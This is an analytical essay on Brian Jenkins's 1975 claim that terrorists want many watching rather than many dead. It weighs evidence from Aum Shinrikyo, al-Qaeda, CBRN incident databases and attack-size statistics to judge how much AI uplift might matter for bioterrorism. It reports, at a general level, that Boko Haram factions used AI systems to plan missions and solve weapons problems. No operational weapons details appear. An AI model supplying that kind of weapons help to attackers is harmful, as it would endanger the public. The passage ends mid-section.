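# Jenkins's dictum that terrorists want many watching, not many dead, and the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism

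## What Jenkins claimed in 1975 and why

In 1975 Brian Michael Jenkins, who directed terrorism research at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California, wrote that "terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". Hoffman (2002), in *Rethinking Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11*, recalls that terrorism researchers widely accepted the remark for decades. Jenkins later revised it.

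Jenkins's dictum is about what terrorists want, whereas worries about AI and biological weapons are mostly about capability, since an AI system might help someone carry out an attack he could not have managed alone. If few attackers want mass deaths, how much does it matter that AI could make mass killing easier?

Jenkins writes in *The New Age of Terrorism* that analysts traditionally judged a threat by an enemy's intentions and capabilities. Intent is wanting to carry out a given kind of attack enough to attempt it. Capability is the skills, materials and organisation needed for an attempt to succeed. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using an AI system. Uplift adds to capability, so its effect depends on how much intent already exists. A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill as many people as possible. If nobody would ever attempt one, doubling the chance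 of success changes nothing, but if many people would and lack only the skill, it changes a great deal.

### Where the sentence comes from

On 19 November 1975, Jenkins testified before the California State Assembly's Committee on Energy and Diminishing Materials, and RAND published the ten-page text as *Will terrorists go nuclear?* (1975). Jenkins (1977) quoted the dictum in *Rand's Research on Terrorism* and cited that testimony as its source. The dictum therefore began as part of an answer to legislators who were worried about nuclear power. Hobson (2023), in *A Lot of People Watching*, also says that Jenkins arrived at it while imagining terrorists with nuclear weapons.

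In a longer version of the dictum, terrorists want people "listening" as well as watching. Hoffman quotes it and gives a page reference to another work from the same year, "International Terrorism: A New Mode of Conflict", a chapter in a volume edited by Carlton and Schaerf. Jenkins first presented that paper at a summer school on disarmament in Urbino, Italy, in August 1974, according to the preface of his *International terrorism* (1975). The longer wording may therefore be more than a year older than the testimony, unless he added it when he prepared the paper for print. The extra word has some significance because it suggests that terrorists have a message and usually demands.

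In January 1975, before his testimony, Jenkins had already written in *High Technology Terrorism and Surrogate War* that killing a lot of people "is seldom an objective of terrorism".

In the *Spectator* of 13 November 1976, Foley's *Sedition on the television* quoted Jenkins as saying that terrorists want "a lot of viewers, not a lot of corpses". Foley summarized his view as being that terrorists "don't really want to kill", which went further than Jenkins had. Even in the words Foley printed, Jenkins added that terrorists do kill, often wantonly, and that the killing is incidental to the publicity.

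### Why a weak group would limit its killing

Miller writes in *Catastrophe Update* that analysts in 1975 were thinking of the IRA in Northern Ireland, ETA in Spain, the Red Brigades in Italy, the Red Army Faction in Germany and a handful of Palestinian groups. None had killed large numbers of people, and all were far weaker than the governments they fought.

Jenkins based his argument on the weakness of terrorist groups. A small group cannot defeat an army, but it can frighten people. Because it has few other means of influence, its violence has to shock. The violence draws attention and spreads alarm, and alarmed people overestimate the group's strength and the importance of its cause.

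Jenkins took the idea from the theory of guerrilla war. Mao Zedong had linked military action to the response of an audience, so a violent act's effect on the people watching could matter as much as the damage to the enemy, or more. Jenkins wrote that terrorism takes this idea to its most violent extreme. Insurgents in European colonies had shown that this approach could work. Their attacks had no military significance but drew the world's attention, and they relied on political pressure at home and abroad to get the colonial army withdrawn.

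This reasoning also led to Jenkins's other famous line from these years, "Terrorism is theater", which also comes from "A New Mode of Conflict". The people watching are the target, and the hostages often mean nothing to their captors.

Attention to terrorism of this kind does not rise in proportion to the number of dead. The Symbionese Liberation Army, an American group with at most a dozen members, got about three years of worldwide coverage from one kidnapping, one murder and one bank robbery, by Foley's count. Eleven Israeli athletes died after Palestinian gunmen attacked the 1972 Munich Olympics. Jenkins told Foley he doubted that the Palestine Liberation Organisation would have won recognition at the United Nations without the attention this kind of violence brought.

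Jenkins wrote in January 1975 that high body counts do not necessarily further a group's objectives and "can provoke a damaging backlash". Most terrorists at the time operated on their own territory, where indiscriminate violence was dangerous for them because they had to live among their victims. Jenkins's argument implies that past some number of deaths, each further death brings a group little extra attention and loses it more support.

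Hobson notes that Jenkins also expected continuing news coverage to make terrorist incidents commonplace and so weaken their effect, and that he thought terrorists might respond by changing their targets or tactics. An audience used to attacks that kill ten people may pay attention only to attacks that kill more. Jenkins nevertheless remained convinced that the principle would hold.

The January 1975 paper lists moral limits first (terrorists, "for the most part, are not wanton killers") and then practical ones, but Jenkins gave his fullest account of these restraints somewhat later. Jenkins (1979), in *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism*, concentrated on political restraints. He argued that a group that killed on a grand scale would risk widespread revulsion and risk alienating its constituency, the people it claims to act for and whose support it wants to keep. He thought terrorists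 invariably overestimate the size of this constituency. Mass killing might also provoke a massive government crackdown with public approval. And if the group's members disagreed sharply about the wisdom of mass murder, one of them might betray the rest. In *The New Age of Terrorism* he added three more restraints: terrorists' image of themselves, their operational codes and their wish to hold the group together.

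His main evidence that the restraints worked was that large attacks were rare. In the 1979 paper he could list only a few incidents from the decade that killed more than 70 people. Two were airliner crashes, which killed 88 people in 1974 and 73 in 1976. An explosion in a Beirut apartment building killed 121 in 1978, though he said it might have been an accident. The deadliest was a theatre fire in Iran, also in 1978, which killed over 400. Nobody claimed credit for the fire, and Jenkins took this as a hint that terrorists were still reluctant to admit to mass murder, even if they sometimes committed it.

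The rarity of mass-casualty attacks is ambiguous evidence, though, because terrorists who do not want to kill thousands will leave much the same record as terrorists who do not know how. Jenkins saw the problem. In *The Potential for Nuclear Terrorism*, a speech he gave in Washington in May 1977, he offered the dictum only as something that "may explain" why terrorists had not used chemical or biological weapons, "apart from the technical difficulties involved". His better evidence was that terrorists had not used ordinary explosives in ways that would produce mass casualties either, although they had them and knew how to use them.

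### Hoaxes before bombs

Jenkins applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons, arguing that the attraction of "going nuclear" came mainly from the word itself. Almost any act that people associated with "atomic" or "nuclear" would frighten them, so terrorists could get most of the benefit without building anything. A well-publicised hoax could alarm the public as much as a real weapon, as long as nobody could tell the difference. In *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, Jenkins (1976) therefore ranked the detonation of a bomb and the deliberate dispersal of toxic nuclear material as the least likely threats, and thought that terrorists might contemplate hoaxes and low-level incidents.

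He also doubted that anyone could use a nuclear weapon to win political gains proportionate to the threat. Threatening to kill thousands to free a handful of prisoners seemed disproportionate to him, and no government would agree to abolish itself. Terrorists who demanded a change of policy would have to maintain the threat for as long as they wanted the policy to last, because once they surrendered the device they could no longer enforce the bargain.

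The record up to then fitted Jenkins's claim. American nuclear facilities had 288 recorded threats or incidents of violence between 1969 and 1975. Of these, 240 were bomb threats and 22 were arson, attempted arson or suspicious fires. The only known casualty was a night watchman wounded by a fleeing intruder. The figures gave no sign that any group was working towards a nuclear bomb, and Jenkins saw no "inexorable linear progression" from small incidents to large ones.

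Jenkins still argued for heavy security against nuclear terrorism because the consequences might be so serious. He called himself a "prudent agnostic" on whether terrorists would ever use nuclear means. He also warned that future nuclear terrorists might not come from any group that existed at the time. In 1967 a panel examining nuclear safeguards for the US Atomic Energy Commission had named "terrorists" as a potential threat, before the rise in international terrorism gave the word much meaning. Ten years later the threat was real, and Jenkins thought the next decade might likewise produce new kinds of adversary that nobody could yet describe, some of them readier to use nuclear means.

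### Three claims in one sentence

The dictum is short enough to carry several meanings, and writers who quote it often slide from one to another.

In his careful statements, Jenkins claimed that most terrorists do not want mass deaths. The qualifiers "seldom", "for the most part" and "relatively rare" recur in his papers of the 1970s, and the official abstract of his testimony is qualified in the same way. A few counterexamples do not refute this claim. But it doesn't specify what proportion of terrorists do want mass deaths, which anyone estimating the risk of an attack needs to know. "Most" would be accurate whether the proportion were one in three or one in a million.

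Jenkins never claimed that no terrorist wants mass deaths. In January 1975 he wrote that the restraints did not rule out a large-scale attack by foreign terrorists or by "local lunatics", and in 1979 he made an exception for "the genuine psychotic". The claim that no terrorist wants mass deaths is far bolder than his, and a single clear exception refutes it. Foley's summary comes close to this bolder claim. So does a belief that, according to Hoffman, had long consoled Americans before September 2001, that terrorists had neither the need nor the interest to annihilate large numbers of people.

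Jenkins also claimed that terrorists could kill more people than they do and choose not to. In the 1977 speech, he said they had not yet gone to the limit of their existing non-nuclear capabilities. Of his claims, this one bears most directly on uplift. If a group already leaves much of its capability unused, a lack of weapons is not what limits it, so a better weapon will not by itself make the group deadlier. But the argument does not apply to someone who would like to kill thousands and does not know how.

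Jenkins also noticed that intent and capability are not entirely separate. In January 1975 he wrote that terrorists might acquire advanced weapons first and think of the targets afterwards. Four years later he thought that a group that obtained a nuclear capability with no particular use in mind would probably find one. If he was right, a tool that makes an attack easier could also increase the desire to attempt one.

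### Where the claim should be weakest

Each restraint on Jenkins's list works only on certain attackers. Fear of alienating a constituency restrains only those who have one. Disagreement over the wisdom of mass murder can split only a group, and a crackdown deters people who have an organisation or a future to lose. Attention is useful mainly to those with a political demand for the audience to consider. An attacker with no constituency, group or demand faces almost none of these restraints. He may still have a conscience and see himself as a decent person, and either can be a strong restraint. The list implies that isolated people who want to commit mass murder have less to stop them, not that isolated people tend towards it.

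Jenkins discussed some of these cases in 1979. Terrorists with "millennial visions", who saw few constituents "this side of Armageddon", might not bother with political calculation. Terrorists who saw their enemies as less than human, because of their skin colour, language or religion, might feel less restraint. A group might also feel less restraint if it wanted revenge for dead comrades, or if it faced imminent defeat and preferred to destroy what it could not have. His example of a group facing defeat was the Secret Army Organisation, which carried out desperate acts of terrorism in Algeria in 1962 as its cause collapsed.

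Jenkins thought such people were not a larger danger because they were mostly incapable of a large operation. The groups with the money, expertise and discipline for one were also the most likely to consider how it could hurt them politically. Those he called psychotics, who usually acted alone, were potential nuclear terrorists by intent but the least able of anyone to get a weapon. He said in 1977 that to get one they would need a "quantum jump" in their own abilities or a change in their surroundings that made the task much easier.

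Uplift from AI would be a change of that second kind, so the lone actors in recent models of AI risk closely resemble the people Jenkins set aside as incapable. He thought the opportunity and capacity for serious nuclear violence could one day reach people willing to use them, but said nobody knew how soon.

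## The case that some attackers do want mass deaths

Bruce Hoffman, whom Jenkins had mentored, challenged the dictum in his 1993 RAND paper *Holy Terror*, which concerned terrorists who kill out of religious duty. Someone who believes that God has ordered the killing has much less reason than a secular group to care what supporters will tolerate. Hoffman thought such terrorists have no constituency except themselves and can regard everyone outside the faith as a fair target.

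Jenkins had already made an exception in 1979 for people with "millennial visions", so the two men disagreed mainly about how common and how capable such people were. By Hoffman's count in *Inside Terrorism* (1998), religious terrorists carried out 25% of international attacks in 1995 and caused 58% of the deaths. This is weak evidence of a trend, because a year's deaths can depend on two or three attacks. Hoffman nevertheless warned, in a passage Miller quotes, of "an even bloodier and more destructive era of violence ahead".

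One of his examples was the truck bomb that Islamist militants set off under the World Trade Center in New York in 1993. Ramzi Yousef, who led the attack, told American agents after his arrest that he had hoped to topple one tower into the other and kill 250,000 people. The bomb killed six, so anyone judging Yousef's intent by the death toll would have mistaken the attack for the limited violence Jenkins had described.

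The historian Walter Laqueur popularized the "new terrorism" thesis with a 1999 book of that name, about fanatics who might obtain weapons of mass destruction. In an earlier essay, *Postmodern Terrorism* (1996), he conceded that 99 of every 100 attempts at mass killing would probably fail, but he worried that the one that succeeded could claim more victims than any previous terrorist attack.

Laqueur's argument is compatible with almost everything Jenkins wrote in the 1970s. Most terrorists may still want an audience and have supporters to lose. But the dictum described groups of that kind, and other kinds of attacker now exist. Even a very small number of these other attackers matters if one successful attack could kill thousands.

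### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-documented attackers who wanted mass deaths belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with the group's former leaders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

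Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse as early as 1985 and at first taught that he and his followers could avert it. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive. Eventually he decided that Aum should bring it about by attacking people. The turning point seems to have been the 1990 parliamentary election, in which Aum spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

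Aum had already killed people by then. Early in 1989 members murdered a follower who wanted to leave, and later that year they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the crimes. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made leaving harder, since everyone involved was now guilty. He found little sign that moral inhibitions slowed the move from killing individuals to attacking crowds.

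Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, around two dozen properties, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Some of its ideas, such as giant mirrors in space and machines for causing earthquakes, came close to science fiction, but it also had a physician and a man with graduate training in biology. In 1990 members released what they believed was a biological weapon near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. They tried again in 1993. Nobody appears to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not realise an attack had taken place.

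These releases are hard to reconcile with the dictum, because Aum made no announcement or demands and publicity seems to have played no part in the plan. If the attempts had worked, many people would have died without knowing who had killed them or why.

Aum had followers whose support it might have lost, but most of them knew nothing about the attacks. Members who worked in the weapons facilities often didn't know what the facilities were for. After the arrests of 1995, 80 to 90% of members left, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. The restraint Jenkins described may well have existed among these members, but it could not affect leaders who kept their plans secret from them.

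On 20 March 1995 Aum released sarin, a nerve agent, on rush-hour trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The trains were converging on Kasumigaseki, the district that houses the National Police Agency. Aum's leaders had expected a police raid, which came two days later, so they probably also wanted to disrupt the investigation. The earlier biological attempts are therefore clearer evidence of a wish for mass death, even though they harmed nobody.

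Hughes (1998), in *Japan's Aum Shinrikyo, the Changing Nature of Terrorism*, compared Aum with the Japanese terrorists of the Cold War and concluded that the nature of terrorism had changed. One strange group is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but Aum does prove that an organisation with money, scientists and thousands of members can want mass deaths, which Jenkins had thought unlikely. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig compares the risk from such groups to Russian roulette.

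### 11 September and the question of permission

Al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people with hijacked airliners on 11 September 2001, several times as many as any earlier terrorist attack had killed. The groups Jenkins studied had held back from killing on that scale. The hijackers needed money, pilots and careful planning, but no scientific breakthrough.

The attack proves that a capable group would kill thousands of strangers if it could. It also proves that such a group need not use biological weapons, which makes it harder to estimate how many would use them.

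Unlike Aum, al-Qaeda had a large constituency, since it claimed to act for Muslims everywhere. Its leaders evidently thought that killing many Americans would win support among the people they cared about. So a constituency can restrain a group from killing some people but not others. Jenkins found this pattern among jihadists in 2006. They argued over how many Muslim bystanders they could accept killing and whether Shiites were allies or apostates, but he thought they seemed ready to murder millions if necessary.

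Some of these attackers also wanted religious permission. In May 2003 Nasir al-Fahd, a militant Saudi cleric, issued a fatwa, or religious ruling, that allowed the use of weapons of mass destruction against Americans. His main argument was that the United States had, by his count, killed nearly ten million Muslims, so Muslims could lawfully kill as many in return. He recanted on Saudi television later that year, while in custody.

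The fatwa can support either side. A cleric had approved killing on a scale beyond anything terrorists had done, and anyone looking for approval could cite him. But he would not have needed to write a legal argument if his readers already accepted such killing, so at least some jihadists must have had doubts.

Al-Qaeda still wants such weapons, although its efforts to acquire them achieved little. Harmouch (2026) finds that the group reaffirms its resolve to acquire them in its recent publications, both to use them and to offset the West's military superiority. Publications are weaker evidence than attempts, because threatening to use such weapons also attracts attention.

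### Jenkins changes his mind

By 2006 Jenkins had largely given up the dictum as a description of current terrorism. He wrote in *The New Age of Terrorism* that many terrorists now want "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". In another book that year, *Unconquerable Nation*, he added that this was not true of all of them.

He gave four reasons the old restraints had weakened. Long and brutal conflicts had hardened the people fighting them. The more squeamish members had dropped out, leaving the others in charge. Terrorism had become so common that it took more deaths to make the headlines. And ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism had replaced political programmes.

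Only the last of these is Hoffman's argument. Squeamish members could leave a secular group as easily as a religious one, and each departure makes the average member more violent without anyone changing their mind. Terrorists who compete for headlines still want an audience, but that now leads them to kill more people.

As evidence, Jenkins pointed to the worst attacks of each decade. They killed tens of people in the 1970s and hundreds in the 1980s, attacks on that scale became more frequent in the 1990s, and 11 September killed thousands. The progression is less tidy than he suggested, because the Iranian theatre fire of 1978, which he omitted, had already killed hundreds. In 2006 he wrote that the scale had grown tenfold almost every decade, but he later put the interval at about fifteen years in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?*

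### What the sizes of attacks imply

The record death toll from a terrorist attack can rise even if terrorists' wishes stay the same. In 2007 Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch found that deaths per attack have a "heavy tail", which means that extreme values are uncommon but not vanishingly rare. Human height, by contrast, clusters around an average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another.

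*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) examines whether 11 September was an outlier. Clauset and Woodard used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, and fitted curves to the roughly 8% that killed ten or more people. The simplest curve was a power law, in which the share of attacks that kill at least x people is proportional to x to the power −1.4. Attacks that kill at least 100 are then about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again.

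They removed the New York attack, which had 2,749 recorded deaths, from the data. The largest remaining attack was a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, which killed about 500 people. Their fitted curve still gave each deadly attack a roughly 1 in 37,000 chance of killing at least 2,749 people. If q is that chance and n is the number of attacks, the chance of at least one attack that large is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about 30% for 13,274 attacks.

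Other curves fitted the data about equally well but gave different estimates. A log-normal curve, whose tail thins faster, gave 11%, and a stretched exponential gave 19%. A power law that also allowed for uncertainty about where the tail begins gave 35%, with a 90% interval from 18 to 67%. Clauset and Woodard therefore put the chance of at least one attack on that scale in those forty years at 11 to 35%. The typical attack killed fewer than ten people, so its size alone would not have shown that the chance was so high.

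Data that stopped in 1998, before the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave similar results. This complicates the arguments of Hoffman and Laqueur as well as Jenkins. If the older data already showed a chance of a very large attack, 11 September is weaker evidence that a new kind of terrorist had appeared.

Clauset and Woodard forecast a 19 to 46% chance of another attack the size of 11 September between 2012 and 2021 if there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and a 4 to 12% chance if there were 400. No single attack in that decade was as large, but one decade is weak evidence for whether the chance was 19% or 46%.

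The method assumes that all attacks worldwide come from one unchanging process and do not affect each other. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that other statisticians questioned this assumption. Clauset and Woodard (2014) replied in *Rejoinder* that attack sizes worldwide form a surprisingly regular pattern, so the frequency of smaller attacks may be a good guide to the chance of large ones.

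The assumption that nothing changes is a serious limitation for biological weapons. Chemical and biological attacks of every size were rare in the data, and projecting the past forward cannot account for a technology that makes them easier. The data also count only actual deaths, so Yousef's bomb is recorded as a six-death attack however many people he hoped to kill. The heavy tail is a good reason not to be reassured by typical attacks, but it is no basis for estimating how many people would choose a weapon that hardly anyone has managed to use.

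### People who want everyone dead

Aum's leaders expected to survive the apocalypse, and al-Qaeda wanted to save Muslims. In *Who Would Destroy the World?* (2018), the philosopher Émile Torres looked for people who might want no survivors at all. Torres described apocalyptic believers, people who think ending life would be a mercy because it would end suffering, radical environmentalists who think the planet would be better off without humans, and people with a private hatred of humanity.

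Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999, belongs with the last of these. He wrote about wanting to wipe out mankind. He and Dylan Klebold planted bombs in the school cafeteria that could have killed hundreds, but the bombs failed, and the pair shot dead 12 students and a teacher. Like Yousef, they killed far fewer people than they had hoped to.

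Hardly any of Jenkins's restraints apply to such people. But many people have written that humanity should end, and very few of them have tried to kill anyone. Even those who do kill may not use the weapons they write about. Bleek notes that the Norwegian terrorist Anders Behring Breivik advocated biological weapons in his manifesto, though no evidence emerged that he had obtained any. In 2011 he killed 77 people with a bomb and guns.

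### Why Aum failed

Aum failed to make a biological weapon work despite its money, its scientists and years of trying, so it may not matter much that a few people would like to make one. Bleek gives this objection considerable weight. Several separate obstacles stood between Aum and a successful attack, and he thinks that if it had overcome one, another would probably have stopped it. Asahara came to suspect that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

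Marshall and Juelich disputed the objection in *War on the Rocks*, an online security magazine, on 20 November 2026. Ovchinsky (2026) summarised their article in Russian under the title *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and bioterrorism"). Marshall and Juelich argue that Aum had less expertise than people assume. The head of its biological programme, Seiichi Endo, had studied veterinary medicine and begun a doctorate in virology, but most of the work lay outside that field, and it also required engineering and other skills he lacked. He handed important tasks to members with no training in biology.

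Marshall and Juelich also blame the way Aum worked. Secrecy kept members away from people who could have helped them. The hierarchy gave technical decisions to people who did not understand them. Rather than wait two months to buy one piece of equipment, Asahara ordered his followers to build it themselves, and it kept breaking down. Rivalry inside the group encouraged members to push projects forward without testing them properly.

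On this account, Aum's failure is poor evidence about what a better-informed group could do, and AI might supply some of what Aum lacked. A secretive group cannot easily recruit ten specialists, but it can question an AI system without recruiting anyone. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told her the group began using AI systems years ago. Its factions set up special units to answer difficult questions and help members improve after failed operations, although none of the work she learned of involved weapons of mass destruction.

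Better advice would probably have helped Endo more than Asahara, who could ignore it and refused to wait two months. Similarly, AI could make the willing but incapable people whom Jenkins had set aside much more dangerous if they fail mostly because they lack knowledge, but it would help them less if they fail mostly because they are paranoid, impatient and unwilling to hear bad news. Aum had both problems, so its history doesn't show how far a group with the same temperament but enough knowledge would get.

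## The case that most attackers still hold back

The historian Isabelle Duyvesteyn argued in *How New Is the New Terrorism?* (2004) that terrorism in the 1990s was less new than Hoffman and Laqueur supposed. Writers had been calling terrorism new since the 1960s, and she thought the latest claim exaggerated the difference between religious and political groups. The IRA was almost entirely Catholic and the nationalists who fought France in Algeria were all Muslims, while al-Qaeda had political aims, such as getting American troops out of Saudi Arabia. Attackers still chose symbolic targets and relied mostly on conventional weapons. She could name only two uses of weapons of mass destruction, Aum's sarin attack and the anthrax letters of 2001, and wrote that "two cases do not form a trend".

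Duyvesteyn's argument only partly supports Jenkins. If al-Qaeda had political aims and wanted publicity, it resembled the groups he had studied, yet it still carried out the attacks of 11 September. Duyvesteyn accepted that the dictum "no longer seems to apply". She thought terrorists have to strike harder over time to get the same effect, and she dated the rise in deaths to the early 1980s, well before anyone blamed it on religious fanatics. More deaths also bring more viewers, so on her account terrorists still want many people watching but no longer avoid killing many. Anyone who thinks attackers still hold back needs narrower evidence about which weapons they choose and how hard they try to get deadlier ones.

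### The attacks that did not come

Timothy McVeigh's truck bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City a month after the Tokyo attack of 1995. After these two attacks, many experts concluded that a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons was only a matter of time. Dolnik (2008), in *13 Years since Tokyo*, pointed out that no such attack had happened yet. He thought the main reason was technical difficulty, but he also thought analysts were measuring intent badly. They would quote a threat from Osama bin Laden and treat it as proof of intent. Dolnik wanted to know how much money and how many people a group would commit to carrying out the threat, and how much risk of discovery it would accept.

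Al-Qaeda does not score highly on that test. It was interested in such weapons, and Harmouch recounts that American forces found writings on biological and chemical warfare in its Afghan compounds. But the biological project it began in 1999 had a starting budget of $2,000 to $4,000, whereas Aum had nearly $1 billion to draw on. Al-Qaeda's leaders may not have known what such a project would cost, though a group that badly wanted the result would presumably have found out.

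Most groups that did use CBRN weapons were not trying to kill thousands either. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, made 751 people ill to influence a local election, and nobody died. The Tamil Tigers attacked a Sri Lankan army camp with chlorine in 1990, when they were running short of ammunition. In 1995 the Chechen commander Shamil Basayev told a Russian television crew where to find a radioactive parcel, which contained no explosive, in a Moscow park, and threatened that there were more. Jenkins had expected terrorists to exploit the fear of anything nuclear in roughly this way.

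The years after 11 September look similar. In late 2006 and 2007 al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq set off a series of bombs containing chlorine, but the deaths apparently came from the explosions rather than the gas. Its successor, the Islamic State, used chlorine dozens of times and made a weak form of mustard agent between 2015 and 2017. The group had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled and taxed more people than live in New York City.

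Smaller plots achieved even less. Plans to use the poison ricin in Britain in 2003, in Cologne in 2018 and in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2025 all ended without an attack. According to *Corona and Bioterrorism* (Blum and Neumann, 2020), the plotters in the Islamic State's most serious attempt tested ricin on a hamster, which survived. By then, jihadists had murdered tens of thousands of people, none of them with a biological agent.

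The anthrax letters of 2001, sent to senators and news organisations, were the deadliest biological attack of recent decades. They killed five people and injured 17. The FBI identified the sender as Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax for the US Army. In 2016 Omar Mateen, an amateur with no training from a terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub, about ten times as many as the letters killed.

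The comparison covers only what the two men did, and the worst biological attack could be far worse than the worst shooting. It is also unclear whether the sender of the letters wanted more deaths. He chose recipients whose fear was certain to make the news, as Jenkins would have predicted. Still, anyone choosing a weapon by its record would not choose this one. Aum spent $30 million on sarin alone, by Dolnik's figures, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway. In 2003, a disturbed man acting alone killed 192 people by setting fire to a subway train in South Korea.

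### Counting the attempts

Researchers at the University of Maryland keep a database of CBRN plots and attacks by non-state groups and individuals with an apparent ideological motive. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, reports 593 events between 1990 and 2024. Biological agents were involved in 22.3% of them, or about 132, but most of those never went beyond a plot. Of the 284 attacks and attempted attacks, 28 were biological, fewer than one a year. Since 2011 every biological attack or attempt has involved a toxin, a poison that a living thing produces and that cannot spread from person to person.

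Binder counts 546 people known to have died from the effects of these weapons in 35 years, though he thinks the real number is higher because information is missing for some attacks. The hijackers of 11 September killed more than five times as many. Events have also become less common since about 2000. The last year with more than ten was 2017, and all the attacks since 2021 were in Ukraine and Russia.

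Published totals for bioterrorism differ widely, mainly because only some include plots. The Global Terrorism Database, which covers only attacks and attempted attacks, lists 38 biological cases among more than 200,000 events between 1970 and 2019, or about 0.02%. An earlier version of the Maryland database, which Binder and Ackerman (2019) introduced in *Pick Your POICN*, listed 517 CBRN events up to 2017, of which 107 were biological. Its biological count was higher because it also included plots and attempts to obtain an agent. The larger totals are more useful for judging intent, since a person who plots and fails has still shown what he wanted.

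None of these lists can include a plot that nobody discovered. The authorities did not notice Aum's biological releases when they happened, and a group that considered such a weapon for a week and then dropped the idea would probably leave no trace. More people must have considered biological weapons than any database records, and nobody knows how many more.

### What terrorists did with a pandemic

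COVID-19 was a rough test of terrorists' intent. They could see what a contagious disease did to the countries they hated, and they needed no scientific training to try to spread it. Blum and Neumann describe white supremacist chat rooms full of talk about biological warfare, and the Islamic State called the virus "one of Allah's soldiers". According to *The Threat*, the introduction to a book about terrorism and the pandemic, the Islamic State and right-wing extremists in particular showed an intention to use the virus as a weapon.

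Very little came of the talk, and the known attempts to infect people were mostly small and opportunistic. RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons* (2022) examines how the Islamic State and al-Qaeda talked about the pandemic and finds no causal link between the pandemic and their interest in biological weapons. Given the difficulties and the easier alternatives, RAND considers either group unlikely to pursue such weapons, though it says the chance is "not zero".

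This is a flawed test because the virus was already spreading everywhere, so a terrorist who spread it further would have added little harm and got little credit. A group that ignored COVID-19 might still be interested in a disease that wasn't already spreading.

The pandemic is better evidence that contagion would deter most groups. COVID-19 spread across borders and infected people of every religion and political opinion. A nationalist group that released such a disease could kill the people it claimed to fight for, and a jihadist group could not keep it away from Muslims. Jenkins had argued that a group would lose the sympathy of its constituency if it killed large numbers of people. A group that used a contagious disease might kill the constituency itself, along with its own members and their families. Dolnik made this point in 2008, noting that the organisers would lose all control once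 the first victims infected others. None of the terrorist manuals on biological weapons he had inspected covered contagious agents.

But this restraint depends on attackers having people they want to protect. In the early 1970s, a small environmentalist group in Chicago called RISE wanted to kill most of humanity and repopulate the Earth with people who shared its views. A disease nobody can control would appeal to a group like that, and COVID-19 may have made it look more practical. Such groups are very rare, but one that forms decades from now could still draw that lesson from the pandemic. The restraint is also weaker for toxins and other agents that do not spread between people, because a group can use them without much danger to its own side.

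### Cautious about weapons, quick to use AI

Terrorists also have a practical reason to avoid unfamiliar weapons, since failure can destroy a group. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian make this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A failed experiment wastes scarce money, exposes the network and embarrasses the group. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Even the 11 September hijackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

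Byman and Subrahmanian therefore expect AI to make unskilled attackers modestly more competent and to matter a good deal for propaganda and recruitment, but not to cause a sharp rise in sophisticated attacks. The historical record partly supports this view. Terrorists took up mass newspapers, television and social media quickly but have adopted new weapons much more slowly. Politicians warned of terrorist cyberattacks for years, yet by May 2026 nobody had confidently traced a destructive one to a terrorist organisation. This is roughly how people who want an audience would behave.

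Juelich's work on Boko Haram fits this picture only in part. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members and concluded that both main factions had adopted AI faster and more systematically than earlier analysts had thought, as HSToday reports in *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The factions used it to plan missions, solve weapons problems and protect their secrecy, and Islamic State members had come to train them in person. These are the recollections of 27 people who left one organisation, so they reveal little about how common such use is elsewhere, but they are much better evidence than speculation about what terrorists might do.

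All the uses the former members described were conventional, as one would expect of a group that is quick to adopt tools but conservative about weapons. But Byman and Subrahmanian's argument depends on experiments being dangerous, and the former members valued AI because it made them less so. One told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). If fear of failure keeps a group away from an unfamiliar weapon, good enough advice could remove that fear, though a group that holds back for the sake of its supporters would still have that reason to do so.

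### Unwilling or unable?

Jenkins had already recognized that a lack of mass-casualty attacks may mean terrorists are either unwilling or unable to carry them out. Most of the record since 2001 doesn't help distinguish between these explanations, but a few cases do.

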